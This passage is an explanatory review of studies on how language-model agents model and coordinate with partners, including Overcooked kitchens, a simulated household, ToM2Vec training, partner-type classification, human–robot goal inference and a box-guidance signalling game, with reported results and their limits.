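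Two agents trained specifically for this game, GAMMA and TALENTS, did much better than BayesBeliefAgent in several settings. In the Ring kitchen with cooking partners, TALENTS earned a reward of 935, four times as much. Goel and colleagues attribute the gap to the language model's weak planning. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 raised the reward in some settings and lowered it in others. The partners moved from job to job but kept the same preferences and overall strategy throughout, whereas a person might change strategy halfway through.

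### When predicting the partner lowered success

In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated household in which one agent plays a person and the other a robot. Both run on the same language model and share tasks such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. Only the agent playing the person can clean, fill or pour things, or switch them on or off. Each agent knows the layout of the house but has to find the objects, and the two can't send each other plans or messages.

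The experimenters tested all eight combinations of three aids, each switched on or off. The first let agents see what a partner in the same room was doing, such as picking up an apple. The second automatically shared what agents in the same room knew about where objects were and what state they were in. The third was an instruction to predict the partner's next action before choosing one's own. Four models attempted 1,000 tasks under each combination. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, without and then with the instruction to predict.

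| Model | Neither aid | Shared objects | Visible partner | Both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 → 55.0 | 54.3 → 56.2 | 58.8 → 56.6 | 62.3 → 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 → 72.9 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 77.5 → 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 → 76.0 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 81.1 → 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 → 75.2 | 82.2 → 75.6 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Asking for a prediction lowered success in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the smallest differences and the one increase could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain so many decreases. The models did follow the instruction, mentioning the partner in 55% to 100% of their reasoning steps, compared with 10% to 53% without it.

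The other two aids mostly helped when used without the instruction to predict. When DeepSeek could see its partner, the share of its actions that were unnecessary fell from 38% to 28%. Sharing object knowledge shortened Gemini's episodes by a quarter but made the smaller Llama less successful. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that this Llama failed to identify its partner as the source of new objects in its record because the shared information didn't include a sender.

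### Recognising an action and anticipating the next

The partner is usually in the middle of an action, so a prediction can match what it is doing now without anticipating what it will do next. Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore scored every prediction twice. The lenient score accepts the partner's current or next action, and the strict score accepts only the next one. If the partner is walking to a table with a cup and will then put the cup down, "walk to the table" is correct only under the lenient score, while "put the cup down" is correct under both.

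The best agents named the right kind of action 56% of the time, which is the lenient score. The best strict score was 35%, and even when the Llama models could see everything in the house, their best was only 46%. A prediction can name the right kind of action but the wrong object, so an agent that relies on its predictions will usually be relying on false ones.

Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent leaves a job undone because it expects its partner to do it, which could explain the loss of success. Unnecessary work fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which is consistent with two agents leaving jobs to each other. DeepSeek's results also fit this explanation, since the loss from predicting shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4 as the robot's lenient accuracy rose from 28% with neither aid to 49% with both. The Llama models did not follow this pattern.

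The set-up may also have contributed. The instruction made the prompt longer and added descriptions of everything the partner could do. Replies were limited to 250 tokens, so a model that used some of them on its partner had fewer left for its own plan.

BayesBeliefAgent succeeded with partner modelling partly because its task was easier. It estimates what its partner is doing now, in a kitchen where it can see every move, while the household agents had to predict what a partner who was often in another room would do next. Mistakes also have different consequences, since an unnecessary interruption leads to one extra consultation, while a wrong prediction can leave a plate on the dining table.

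Poor visibility explains only part of the harm from predicting a partner's intention. When both agents could see everything, the larger Llama lost at most 1.6 points by predicting, but the smaller one lost up to 6.2. Goel and colleagues' results can't show whether predicting is harmful in itself, because every version of BayesBeliefAgent had to write down its partner's intention before its own plan.

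### What a better guess is worth

If poor predictions of the partner are the problem, accurate ones should help. Sivakumaran and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B in Overcooked. Across three layouts, the model averaged 94.7 points on its own, 96.4 when the prompt told it to reason about its partner, and 117.7 when the experimenters gave it the partner's actual next action and intention.

Their method, ToM2Vec, trains the model to get closer to this level. They argue that a sentence about a partner tends to commit the agent to a single guess, while a list of numbers inside the model can represent several possibilities at once. During training, the partner is a copy of the same model, so the experimenters can record its internal state as it reasons. They sample this record ten times and train the agent to produce ten similar lists of numbers from its own observations. During play, the agent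 first produces these lists, then reasons and acts with them in its context.

The trained agent averaged 106.7, about halfway between the untrained model and the one with access to its partner's real thoughts. Training the model to write out its partner's reasoning raised its score only to 97.6. The trained agent also did better with partners from other developers, scoring 17 points more than the untrained one when paired with GPT-5.4. The training requires a partner whose reasoning the developer can record, but the agent can later work with a different partner.

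### Recognising a partner's type in twenty steps

A partner's preferences may last even though its current job can change in seconds. Wallace and colleagues trained five types of cook: one with no special preference, three that favour pots, plates or serving, and one that mixes these habits. GPT-5 classifies a cook by counts of its actions in its first 20 steps, and that type determines how the agent responds.

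Given only a description of each type, GPT-5 identified the right one 66% of the time in Cramped Room, 39% in Asymmetric Advantage (where one cook is closer to the important stations) and 35% in Coordination Ring. When the prompt also included summaries of similar past cooks, its accuracy rose to 92%, 77% and 96%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, reached 96%, 69% and 81% using the same counts.

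Recognising the partner's type did not always improve the score. In Asymmetric Advantage, the agent that used GPT-5 with past examples scored 182 points on average, while one that ignored its partner's type and always played the same way scored 190. An agent given the true type from the start scored 272. The GPT-5 agent also chooses a response only once, after step 20, so it would not adjust if its partner changed its habits later.

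### A robot with a human partner

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tested goal inference by pairing each of five people with a robot arm to build a structure from nine coloured pieces. The person and the robot each had a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and the finished structure had to match both. For each picture the person might have, a language model predicted what the person would do and compared that with what they had done.

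The pairs needed 5.2 steps on average with this inference and 6.4 without it. Five participants are too few to establish such a small difference. The participants could also talk to the robot, so it didn't rely on their actions alone.

The third robot in the comparison used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and four of the five people gave up on it in frustration. In simulation, two such policies had completed the task together in every trial, in an average of five steps, but the policy failed every time it was paired with a language-model planner. Specialised Hanabi programs show the same weakness in cross-play.

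### Watching a partner without following it

In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested agents run on 11 vision-language models with at most 15 billion parameters, in 200 trials per model. One agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward and has to guide or mislead the other. Both can move, turn and change their facial expression over ten rounds, and they speak in three of them. At the end, the second agent gets the box it is closer to.

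Most models gave no clear signals, but InternVL 14B's informed agent consistently moved and looked toward the right box when it was meant to help. The other agent's choice hardly depended on these signals, though. On a scale from −1 (always choosing against them) to 1 (always following them), that agent scored close to zero in every condition. A system with a separate module for reasoning about beliefs reached 0.90 in one condition, so an agent can follow such signals in this game.

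The two models tested with blank images reached the expected outcome about as often as they did with the real ones. They may have relied on the text accompanying each image, which included the positions of the agents and boxes. Despite the study's title, none of its main measures records what the second agent believed about the boxes, so it may have inferred the right box but failed to walk to it, or it may never have made the inference.
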